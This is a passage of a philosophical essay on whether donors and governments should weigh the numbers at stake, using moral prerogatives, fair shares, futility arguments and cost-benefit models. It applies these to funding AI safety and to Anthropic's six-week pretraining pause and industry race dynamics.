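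A government can also appeal to the kind of advance agreement that Taurek allowed for his Coast Guard ship. In a footnote, Francis reports Michael Otsuka's suggestion that such an agreement could justify saving the greater expected number. Suppose Arthur's ten patients come from the same country as the 100 million citizens, and nobody yet knows who will fall ill. Each citizen has a one in ten million chance of being among the ten, but the research lowers each citizen's risk of death by five in ten million, so a policy of funding it would give everyone a better chance of survival.

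Moreno accepts agreements of this kind but points out that they can't include future generations. People alive now know which generation they belong to, so they would have no reason to accept a rule that always put later people first. A private donor usually has no such agreement to appeal to.

### Who pays for the extra safety?

The ten patients' claims outweigh the case for Arthur's research because they are so strong. Tiny reductions in risk are much easier to justify when others would lose only money. On the figure Jones uses, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, so 40 more years are worth about $10 million without discounting. Raising someone's chance of living those years by five in ten million is worth $5. If a tax of $1 per citizen would pay for the research, and the money wouldn't otherwise save anyone, each citizen would gain more than they lost, so nobody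 would have an ex ante claim against the tax.

In Jones's model, people would give up about 6 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. If slower AI development lowered everyone's risk of death by one percentage point and cost everyone 2 per cent of their income, it would be in each person's interest, so a theory that restricts aggregation would permit it, however large the world's total loss of income.

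But as one commenter on the Rethink Priorities post pointed out, a pause in AI development could also lead to the deaths of people whom AI-aided medical research would have saved. Suppose that a one-year pause denies a 20 per cent chance of a cure to each person who would die that year without one, but lowers everyone else's risk of death by one percentage point. About 60 million people die each year, so the pause would lead to 12 million deaths in expectation and prevent roughly 80 million. Each dying person's claim against the pause has a strength of 20, compared with 1 for each other person's claim in favour of it.

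Full aggregation and Francis's view both favour the pause on these invented figures. A strict contractualist who compares claims one pair at a time would oppose it, because no one gains as much from the pause as a dying patient loses. For a partial view that discounts claims before testing their relevance, the answer depends on whether someone may refuse to take on a 1 per cent risk of death that would spare a stranger a 20 per cent risk. Many people would say yes. If they are right, the claims in favour of the pause count, and together they outweigh the claims against it.

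A donor to a campaign for the pause faces the same comparison, even though one gift hardly changes the chance of a pause. If the gift raises that chance by one in a billion, it divides both the dying patients' claims and everyone else's by a billion, so the ratio between them is still 20 to 1. The gift looks very weak only when compared with something the donor could do with near certainty, such as paying for a child's treatment.

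## May people weigh their own lives and projects above the numbers?

A donor who compares a campaign with a hospital has already decided to give the money away, but most people think it is often permissible to keep it. Someone who spends $80 on dinner doesn't have to show that the dinner does more good than nets over a waste pond.

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) denies that people may weigh their own lives and projects above the numbers. Singer argued that anyone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning must wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He thought the same principle covers famine relief: people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. Few things a well-off person buys are as important as a life, so a well-off person who follows this principle must keep giving until a further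 gift would harm them nearly as much as it would help someone else. Utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most wellbeing, is just as demanding. Andreas Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* argues that, under utilitarianism, most of the money would not even go to today's poor, because duties to improve the far future would take precedence.

The standard alternative comes from Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). A reason is agent-relative if it depends on who is acting. Ben, for example, has a reason to pay for Ann's schooling that a stranger doesn't have, because Ann is his daughter. Scheffler argued that people naturally care about their own lives and projects far more than an impartial observer would, and that morality should leave room for this. He therefore defended an agent-relative prerogative. Mogensen's *Staking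 Our Future* describes it as letting people care about their own interests out of proportion to their impartial importance. The prerogative is only a permission, so people may still give more if they want to.

### A multiplier or a cap

Scheffler's prerogative works as a multiplier. Let c be what an act costs the person who does it and B the good it does for others, both measured in lives, and let M be the extra weight that people may give themselves. Morality requires the act only if

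B > M × c

Scheffler did not fix a value for M. If M is 1,000, a person may refuse to give up their life unless this would save more than 1,000 others in expectation. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in eight million saves 1,000 present lives in expectation, so a person may no longer refuse if their sacrifice would cut the risk by more than that.

Smaller sacrifices become compulsory at much lower numbers. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use, then $10,000 is worth a thousandth of a life.

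| Sacrifice | Cost in lives | Lives saved in expectation above which it is compulsory | Equivalent cut in the risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's life | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| A career worth a tenth of one's life | 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 80 million |
| $10,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |
| $80 | 0.000008 | 0.008 | 1 in a trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If smaller sums work in proportion, a $10,000 gift cuts the risk by one in ten billion. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the gift saves 0.8 of a present life in expectation. A donor with a multiplier of 1,000, who may give their own interests 1,000 times the weight of other people's, is then just about permitted to refuse. But Greaves,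 MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, put the expected number of future people at 100 trillion or more. If those people count too, the gift saves about 10,000 lives in expectation, and the donor would need a multiplier of at least ten million to be permitted to refuse.

A multiplier is therefore a poor defence of flat responses. Under it, the most a person can be required to give up is B ÷ M, which doubles whenever the number of lives doubles. On the figures above, a person must be prepared to pay up to $10,000 to save one child and up to $100,000 to save ten, at least until each further dollar lost starts to hurt them more.

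A fixed cap on what morality can require of a person, such as a tenth of their income, does produce a flat response, because the cap stays the same whatever the stakes. Someone who earns $50,000 and has given $5,000 owes nothing more, whether 2,000 people are still in danger or eight billion. This inflexibility also makes the cap hard to believe, since a person who had reached it could keep a dollar that would save everyone on Earth.

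Neither rule can be a general licence to put oneself first. Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that Scheffler's multiplier would allow someone to kill a rich uncle for an inheritance of $10,000. On the figures used here, it would allow the killing for any sum above that. The usual repair is to let people refuse to help but not do harm. A bystander who declines to pay for AI safety research can then appeal to the prerogative, but a developer who puts everyone at risk to get rich can't.

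### A fair share

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that fairness limits how much morality can demand of each person. On his view, helping others is a shared task, and nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Suppose a relief effort costs $1 billion and ten million people are equally able to pay for it. Each owes $100. If nine million of them give nothing, the other million still do their duty by giving $100 each, although the effort is $900 million short.

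A person's fair share depends on what the rescue costs and how many people can contribute, not directly on how many lives it saves. If nets that save 2,000 birds cost as much as nets that save 200,000, each household's share is the same, but if the larger rescue costs a hundred times as much, each share is a hundred times as large. Under Murphy's rule, a person therefore owes the same amount when more people remain in need because others have failed to give, but owes more when a second earthquake doubles the cost of the rescue.

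Emergencies are the hardest cases for the rule. If two children are drowning in front of two adults and one adult walks away, the other does half the work by rescuing one child. But almost nobody would say that this adult may then leave if they could easily save the second child too. Charity may be different, since a donor who always made up for other people's failures might never be finished. Still, the first adult's refusal to help doesn't weaken the second child's claim to be rescued.

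### Equal gifts, unequal rescues

A limit on duty could explain why a shopper in Atlanta would write $80 on any of the three forms, but it doesn't fit the surveys very well. In the San Francisco headline study, people offered about $20 to clean up waste dumps and $3.48 to help reptiles, so they were not all stopping at the same limit. A sensible cap would also cover all of a household's giving, so it is an odd reason to spend the whole amount on waterfowl. Still, someone who reasoned this way would have a respectable defence of equal gifts.

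Being allowed to put their own lives and projects first would not justify people in valuing different numbers of lives equally. Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) shows why with an example. A building is about to collapse on two children, and a passer-by can save one or both of them, but either rescue will crush the passer-by's arms. The passer-by may save neither child, because the sacrifice is so great. But it would be wrong to save only one, since saving the other as well would do the passer-by no further harm.

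The prerogative allows the passer-by to refuse to sacrifice their arms, but it doesn't justify a preference for smaller rescues. Likewise, a donor who has already set aside $80 can't appeal to personal cost when choosing between nets that save 2,000 birds and nets that save 200,000. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar distinction. Their case for helping the far future is clearer when a person is choosing where to give a set amount than when the person is deciding how much to keep.

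### Do high stakes override the permission?

Greaves and MacAskill argue that prerogatives have limited force when the stakes are very high. They hold that a person ought to choose an option close to the best if a great deal of good is at stake, doing so breaks no serious moral prohibition, and the prerogatives involved are comparatively minor. They also hold that the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

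Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley support the first premise with two versions of the pond case. A passer-by may stay dry rather than fetch a child's football from the pond, even if the child would gain more than the passer-by would lose, but must wade in if the child is drowning. On a larger scale, war can plausibly override people's ordinary permission to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and avoid serious danger.

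The premise allows that parents may always save their own child, however much good they could do elsewhere. It is also compatible with an absolute limit on the sacrifices morality can require, although Greaves and MacAskill think that rich societies and most of their members are far from reaching it. So the argument applies to sacrifices smaller than one's life, such as giving $10,000 or changing careers, and doesn't show that anyone must die to reduce the risk of extinction slightly.

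Mogensen replies that "high stakes" is ambiguous. If it means stakes high enough to outweigh personal permissions, the principle is true by definition and doesn't help us decide any case. If it only means that a lot of value is at stake, he thinks the principle is false. His counterexample is Scanlon's case of a technician in pain whose rescue would interrupt the broadcast of a match. With enough viewers, the pleasure of watching without interruption adds up to more good than ending the technician's pain, yet surely one may rescue him.

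That example gives little support for ignoring extinction, because it involves small pleasures, whereas extinction would mean eight billion deaths. Mogensen himself says nobody should take seriously a rule that always puts one identified patient ahead of vaccinating any number of people. Heikkinen thinks longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would do better to argue against limits on aggregation than to try to accommodate them.

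Mogensen's main reply concerns people who don't exist yet. He imagines a woman, Hiroko, who is planning to have a child. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. He assumes that blindness lowers a person's wellbeing, so waiting would be better. But the blind child would have a life worth living and could not have existed otherwise. Mogensen thinks it reasonable to conclude that Hiroko may conceive now. If she faced the same choice thousands of times, the total difference in value would be enormous, but she would presumably still be free to conceive without waiting each time.

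He explains this with a distinction that the philosopher Joshua Gert draws between justifying and requiring an act. People may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to save a life at great risk to themselves. They may also stay at home playing video games rather than run that risk. But they may not skip the lunch just to play video games. So the chance to save a life at great risk can justify acts that would otherwise be wrong, even though it doesn't require people to give up their video games. Mogensen suggests that the prospect of creating happy people might likewise justify sacrifices without ever requiring them.

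If he is right, the donor considering a $10,000 gift can leave out the 10,000 future lives and count only the 0.8 of a present life. That greatly changes what a multiplier requires, but not the value of protecting the eight billion people who already exist. Greaves and MacAskill also think that replies of this kind would weaken the case for climate policy, even though governments clearly ought to act. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born.

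In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, Charlotte Unruh argues that people have no general duty to do good, so they don't need a prerogative to protect them from one. She thinks people should help others often enough, but have a good deal of freedom over whom they help and how. Protecting future generations is one of many ways to do their part.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies to her in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* that this would excuse indifference even when helping requires no sacrifice. He imagines someone with a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. It would be indecent to refuse to press it because one's own cause is music. He then adds a second button that would support the arts, and only the button pressed first will work. Some people might say that one may choose the arts over a single life, but hardly anyone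 would say so if the other button prevented a genocide.

These cases suggest that people have less freedom to choose their causes as the stakes grow. A donor's devotion to music could excuse ignoring a small rescue, but it is a much weaker excuse for ignoring a good chance to protect eight billion people. Chappell adds that good people want to act well, not just avoid breaking a duty. Donors who agree with him will care about the numbers even after giving all they are obliged to give.

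### When the donor is also a victim

Human extinction would kill every donor and taxpayer, so people who put their own lives first have a strong reason to prevent it. The shoppers in Atlanta had no such reason to save birds from the oil ponds, because the ponds did not threaten their own lives.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates what a purely selfish society should pay to reduce this risk. He takes the development of AI as given, whereas in his earlier models he examined how much risk to accept in return for growth. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to more than 5 per cent of GDP a year. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic,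 when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent, though Jones sees little reason to think that this was the right amount.

Selfish people should also respond to the number of deaths. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would kill people at random. If it would kill eight million of the world's eight billion people, each person's risk of dying is one in 100,000, and removing that risk is worth $100 to an American. If it would kill everyone, removing the risk is worth $100,000, a thousand times as much. Someone who offers the same amount to prevent either disaster is neglecting their own safety as well as other people's. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* also considers disasters that kill a random fraction of the population, and notes that most people would pay far more to avoid a 5 per cent chance of dying than to avoid a 5 per cent fall in consumption.

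What people would pay to remove a risk is not necessarily what they should spend on it, because the spending may not work. In Jones's model, a society that spends x faces a risk of

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In his main example, everyone faces a 1 per cent risk of death ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

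Jones also gives a rough test for when to spend nothing. After ten years, the average American would have about 30 years left, worth roughly 120 times a year's consumption after discounting. In his simple economy, where consumption equals GDP, removing half of a 1 per cent risk of losing those years is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP per person. Multiply this by the number of years of spending and by the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate:

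0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3

Society should spend something if the result is above 1. If the spending were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones drew them at random in ten million simulations. The first row of the table shows his selfish case, with an initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The second row adds as many future people as are alive today, and the third shows the selfish case again but with an initial risk of up to 10 per cent.

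| Case | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs where at least 1% of GDP is best | Runs where nothing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Some concern for future people | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Selfish, higher possible risk | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is best in about two-thirds of the selfish runs. That share depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that the spending is worthwhile. Economists have a lot of evidence about what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death, but almost none about how much safety hundreds of billions of dollars would buy. Jones assumed that a year's GDP could eliminate anything from none to 99 per cent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. His results make a good case against dismissing large budgets as absurd, but a much weaker one for any particular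 budget.

They also depend on people spending together. On the lower bound from Greaves and MacAskill, a $100 gift reduces the donor's own risk of death by one in a trillion, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to them. But if Americans together spent $1 billion, the lower risk would be worth $100 to each of them, at a cost of about $3 each. A selfish citizen should vote for that tax and, if the vote fails, keep the money. (Whether a small contribution is really as futile as this makes it look is a separate question.)

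### What may a government ask of its citizens?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including wastewater monitoring to detect new diseases and research on making AI systems do what people intend. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including perhaps $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They also expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

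If such a catastrophe kills at least five out of nine people, the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if we count only the benefit to them.

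The least well-supported number in this calculation is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems plausible, but it isn't a measurement. Given their other cautious assumptions, the package's benefits would match its costs if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 points. The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley think the whole package is more likely to lower the risk by 0.5 points.

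A tax also fits Murphy's rule better than a fundraising campaign does. It makes everyone who can afford it contribute, so nobody has to make up for others who refuse. If Americans divided $400 billion equally, each would pay about $120 a year for ten years. People who accept a cap on sacrifice would also have little reason to object, since the added safety would be worth more to most of them than what they paid.

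A government has no career or family of its own to protect. This may partly explain why, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel observed, public morality tends to pay more attention to consequences than private morality does. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) likewise suggest that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. But a government spends the money of people who do have lives of their own. If each citizen may refuse an extreme sacrifice, it is hard to see why officials may impose one on all of them for the sake of future generations.

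Perhaps a whole generation can also give itself some priority. Some philosophers think that people may care less about remote descendants, much as parents may favour their own children over strangers. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), Mogensen argues that this view is most defensible for decisions that concern the global community as a whole. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that such partiality could justify discounting the future enough to defeat their argument. In any case, partiality towards itself would give the present generation no reason to neglect its own survival.

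Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not act as if preventing the existence of future people were an overwhelming loss. Such a policy could justify very high taxes, cuts to medical care and sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and most voters would reject it. A policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require far less of them and, according to Shulman and Thornley, reduce existential risk by almost as much. The main exceptions are measures such as refuges, which could help civilisation recover but would do little for the people left outside. They want longtermists to persuade the public that refuges are worth paying for, and governments to build them only if the public agrees.

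## Is it rational to feel that one person's contribution is futile?

A government can put billions of dollars into AI safety, but a citizen who gives $100 may feel that the money makes no difference. If nothing a person does will affect a disaster, it hardly matters to their decision whether the disaster threatens eight million people or eight billion. A sense of futility could therefore justify ignoring the numbers, provided it is accurate.

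There is some evidence that this feeling is often not rational. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) studied how people who can help one person respond to learning of others they can't help. In the first study, 94 students at Göteborg University each received seven 10-kronor coins and could give any of them to Save the Children. Some read about one hungry child, either a girl or a boy. Others read about both children and learned that their money would go to only one of them. The first group gave 26.5 kronor on average and the second gave 20.2, although the gift would help one child either way.

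Perhaps they disliked not knowing which child would benefit. In the second study, 104 students either saw a girl called Nayani alone, saw her with six children they could not help, or saw all seven without learning which one they could help. On a scale from 0 to 7, the warm glow they expected from donating averaged 3.3 for Nayani alone and 2.5 when they saw her beside the other six. Uncertainty therefore can't be the whole explanation. The third study, with 543 Americans and a scale from 0 to 100, found averages of 55 for a child alone, 51 beside one child out of reach and 47 beside six. (When people could help two children, adding a third out of reach had no consistent effect.)

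The effect persisted when students compared the cases. In two more studies, 143 and 48 students rated several scenes in turn, the last of which showed a single child. They expected more warm glow from helping that child than from helping six children while a seventh went without.

The last two studies tested why children out of reach lower the warm glow of helping. Six plain shapes beside the child did not lower it, but six unpleasant photographs, including one of a shark, lowered it about as much as six children out of reach did. A picture of a shark is irrelevant to how much good a donation does, so no rational reconstruction can justify this response.

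Only the first study measured donations, and several later results barely reached statistical significance in groups of a few dozen people. But the results are a good reason not to treat a feeling of futility as evidence that a gift is futile. It is reasonable to be sad about the six children, but the gift still feeds the seventh. A donor to AI safety is in a different position, because nobody can promise that the gift will help anyone.

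### No difference, a small one or a small chance

People who call a contribution futile may mean that it makes no difference, makes a very small difference, or has only a very small chance of making one. Someone who joins a rescue that already has enough rescuers makes no difference. Someone who adds a pint of water to a tank shared by 10,000 thirsty people gives each of them one more drop. A voter in a national election will almost certainly change nothing, but might decide who wins.

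Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes several mistakes people make about such cases. One is to divide the total good by the number of contributors. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. If a fifth person joins them, each one's share is 20 lives, so the fifth would seem to do more good there than by saving ten other people elsewhere. But the other four would save the miners anyway, so the fifth would save no additional miners and the ten people elsewhere would die.

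Dividing the total can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose that only four people can reach the platform, and one of them could save 50 people somewhere else. That person's share of the hundred miners is 25, so going elsewhere looks better. But if that person leaves, all hundred miners will die. One should compare what will happen if one acts with what will happen if one doesn't, rather than count one's share of the total.

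Another mistake is to ignore small chances. Parfit cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely divided American state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate would bring an average benefit of b to each of 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of one vote is

200,000,000 × b ÷ 100,000,000 = 2b

Someone who cares about other people therefore has good reason to vote if the average benefit is more than half of what voting costs.

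Small chances also add up when people take them often. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If 100 reactors each had 1,000 parts, and each part had a one in a million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

Parfit also thinks it a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very large numbers of people, but he admits that this claim is harder to defend. One can plausibly deny that a benefit nobody notices is a benefit at all, but it is much less plausible to treat a very small chance as zero. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so a donation to prevent it offers a very small chance of changing whether everyone dies, rather than a benefit too small to notice.

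### One act in N

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, turns the point about chances into a general argument. A butcher doesn't order a new chicken after every sale. Suppose he orders a crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. Then one customer in 25 causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds, and the other 24 customers have no effect. A customer who doesn't know which sale triggers the order should expect to add

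(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

If N is the size of the crate and one act in N triggers an effect of size N, the expected effect of each act is one. A larger crate doesn't change this, because it makes the effect bigger and less likely in the same proportion.

The weak point is the assumption that each customer has a one in N chance of making a difference. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough to tell that their chance is far lower. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 the next month only if he sells more than 18,000. On Kagan's reasoning, one more sale should lead to about one more shirt, since 5,000 sales would lead to 5,000 shirts. But it is almost impossible that exactly 18,000 other people will buy one this month. The unsold shirts absorb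 any small change in demand.

Suppose the number of other sales follows a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is then about one in 80 billion. Multiplying that by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of about 0.00000006 of a shirt.

The same calculation can also give a result far above one. If sales averaged 18,000 with the same spread, the chance of hitting the threshold exactly would be about one in 1,250, and one more purchase would lead to about four extra shirts on average. Budolfson is right that one can't assume that each act has the average effect. He shows that the effect depends on how close the threshold is, so a contribution can be more valuable than the average as well as less.

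Buffers also don't give individuals an excuse that groups lack. When Richard expects to sell 15,000 shirts, 2,000 extra customers acting together would almost certainly change nothing either. And real buffers may shrink or grow with demand, since a shop that sells less for months will probably keep less in reserve.

A donor to AI safety can sometimes find out where the threshold is. A research group with more money than it can spend will save another $10,000, while the same gift might let a group that is about to run out of money keep a researcher. A letter to a legislator might matter a good deal if a bill could pass by a single vote, but it does almost nothing if the bill is sure to lose by fifty.

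### Helping without making the difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that every case has a threshold. In an example of Parfit's, 10,000 people each have a pint of water to share among 10,000 men suffering from thirst in a desert. If everyone gives, each man gets a pint, but one person's pint adds only a ten-thousandth of a pint to each man's drink. It seems possible that no single addition this small ever makes anyone feel better.

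Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that taking part in the effort or expressing solidarity isn't reason enough to give. If a pint is useless, it is hard to see how pouring it in counts as doing one's part to relieve thirst. If the point is only to express concern, a person could keep the water and hold up a banner instead. A satisfactory answer must explain how the pint could help the men.

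Nefsky's own answer is that an act can help without making the difference. As Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets it out, an act can help to bring about an outcome if two things are true when the person acts:

1. The outcome might fail to occur at least partly because too few people act in this way.
2. The outcome might occur at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates the conditions with passengers who bail out a sinking ship with buckets. If pumps are certain to start in time to save the ship, the bailing is superfluous, even if it happens to keep the ship afloat until they start. Without the pumps, every bucket could help, though perhaps no single bucket determines whether the ship sinks.

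But Asker thinks the account fails by Nefsky's own standards. Nefsky objects to arguments from expected value because they sometimes give people no reason to contribute, or one so weak that a little inconvenience outweighs it. Asker argues that Nefsky's reason to help has the same problem in some cases. In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that people have any reason to help in Nefsky's sense when they can't make a difference.

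The account is also of limited use to donors, because it can explain why bailing is worthwhile but not whether someone should bail or use the time to pull a drowning passenger out of the sea. A donor choosing between AI safety and a hospital needs to know roughly how much good each gift would do, and there seems to be no way to know that without estimating each gift's expected effect.

### What is one chance in ten billion worth?

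On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, a $10,000 gift lowers the risk of extinction from AI by one in ten billion. With eight billion people now alive, that saves 0.8 of a life in expectation. The gift is hardly futile, though giving the money to a hospital that could save a child for $5,000 would do more for people now alive.

This reduction in risk cannot be measured. It comes from a judgment about how much $1 billion would reduce the risk, with that effect divided equally among 100,000 gifts of $10,000. The division assumes that every gift does the average amount of good, which is the step Budolfson criticises. If the judgment about the $1 billion is wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction, the gift saves between 0.008 and 80 lives in expectation.

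It's also uncertain whether the gift would lower the risk at all. Research that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more useful, which could attract investment and speed up the development of dangerous ones. A badly designed slowdown could hand the lead to a less careful developer. Suppose that the gift has a probability p of lowering the risk by one in ten billion and otherwise raises it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is then

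0.8 × (2p − 1)

If p is 75 per cent, the gift saves 0.4 of a life in expectation. At 60 per cent it saves 0.16, and at 50 per cent it saves none.

Doubt about whether a gift will help or harm is a better reason for keeping one's money than the gift's small size, but it applies to governments too. A government that spends $1 billion on the same research multiplies the expected effect by 100,000, even if the research does more harm than good. Unlike the donor, though, the government can pay for studies that make p less uncertain before it spends the rest.

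### If I don't build it, someone else will

Engineers and companies that build AI often defend their work by saying that others would do it anyway. Parfit gives an example in which this kind of reasoning is correct. Someone can save either J's life or K's arm, and knows that another person will save J if they don't. They should save K's arm, because J will live either way. Similarly, an engineer who turns down a job at an AI company may just be replaced by somebody slightly less able. Refusing then changes the outcome only by the difference between what the two engineers would do.

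Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applies a version of the argument to a whole company. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) puts numbers on the dilemma. If AI has about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 per cent when any of its rivals does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone.

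The conclusion depends on how the rivals respond. Suppose that if Anthropic stopped, there would be a probability q that every other developer would stop too until the technology was safer, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent. Stopping is then better if

0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

This is true when q is above about 57 per cent. The company should continue if its rival will race whatever happens, and stop if its rivals are likely to follow its example.

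The argument deserves suspicion when a company uses it about itself. Every developer can say it is more careful than the others, and they can't all be right. Replacement is also rarely immediate or complete, so a company that leaves the race may delay the technology even if somebody else eventually builds it.

People can truthfully say that their own act made no difference and still have acted wrongly. In another of Parfit's cases, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes the outcome worse, given what the other does, but Parfit holds that both act wrongly because together they kill him. Similarly, if two AI companies each released a system that would have been enough on its own to kill everyone, each could say that the other would have done so anyway, but everyone would still be dead because of what they did together. Parfit adds that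 people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and whether they could persuade the others to join them.

### What did a six-week delay achieve?

Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of a company slowing down on its own when it delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

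The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that in a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than the six-week delay partly because the company's other research continues. The group also modelled a rule that would make companies wait before using each new AI model to help develop the next ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

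| Measure | Median delay until AI does all AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of that.

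A delay of two or three days can matter a great deal when it affects eight billion people. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and every day contributed equally, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.007 percentage points. That would save roughly 550,000 present lives in expectation. The figure of one percentage point is invented, and one would have to subtract whatever people lose by getting the benefits of AI later.

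The two to three days also don't measure the delay's main intended benefit, which is how much safer six weeks of work on security and alignment will make Anthropic's next model. Better security could matter far more than the lost time if thieves would otherwise have stolen the weights, but if the work achieves little, the delay may be most of what the company gains.

### Signals and agreements

A company can also slow down to influence its rivals. Amodei says that job candidates often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy. Such examples have more force when they come from the leading company, but he admits that being the leading company also speeds up the whole field.

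Rivals show some sign of listening. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September call for a slower pace on the day he made it. But a company gives up very little by agreeing in public. A delay is more convincing if it is expensive and if outsiders can check it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and was moving to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

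In the earlier calculation, a good signal raises q, the probability that everyone else will stop if one company does. Whether that is enough depends on what the companies want. If each would rather slow down as long as the others do, they mainly need assurance that nobody is cheating. If each would rather race while the others wait, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it, and one company's example won't persuade the others to stop without some means of enforcement. The danger of extinction makes the first case more plausible than it would be for an ordinary product, since a company gains nothing by winning the race if its system kills everyone. But executives who think their own systems are safe may still prefer to race.

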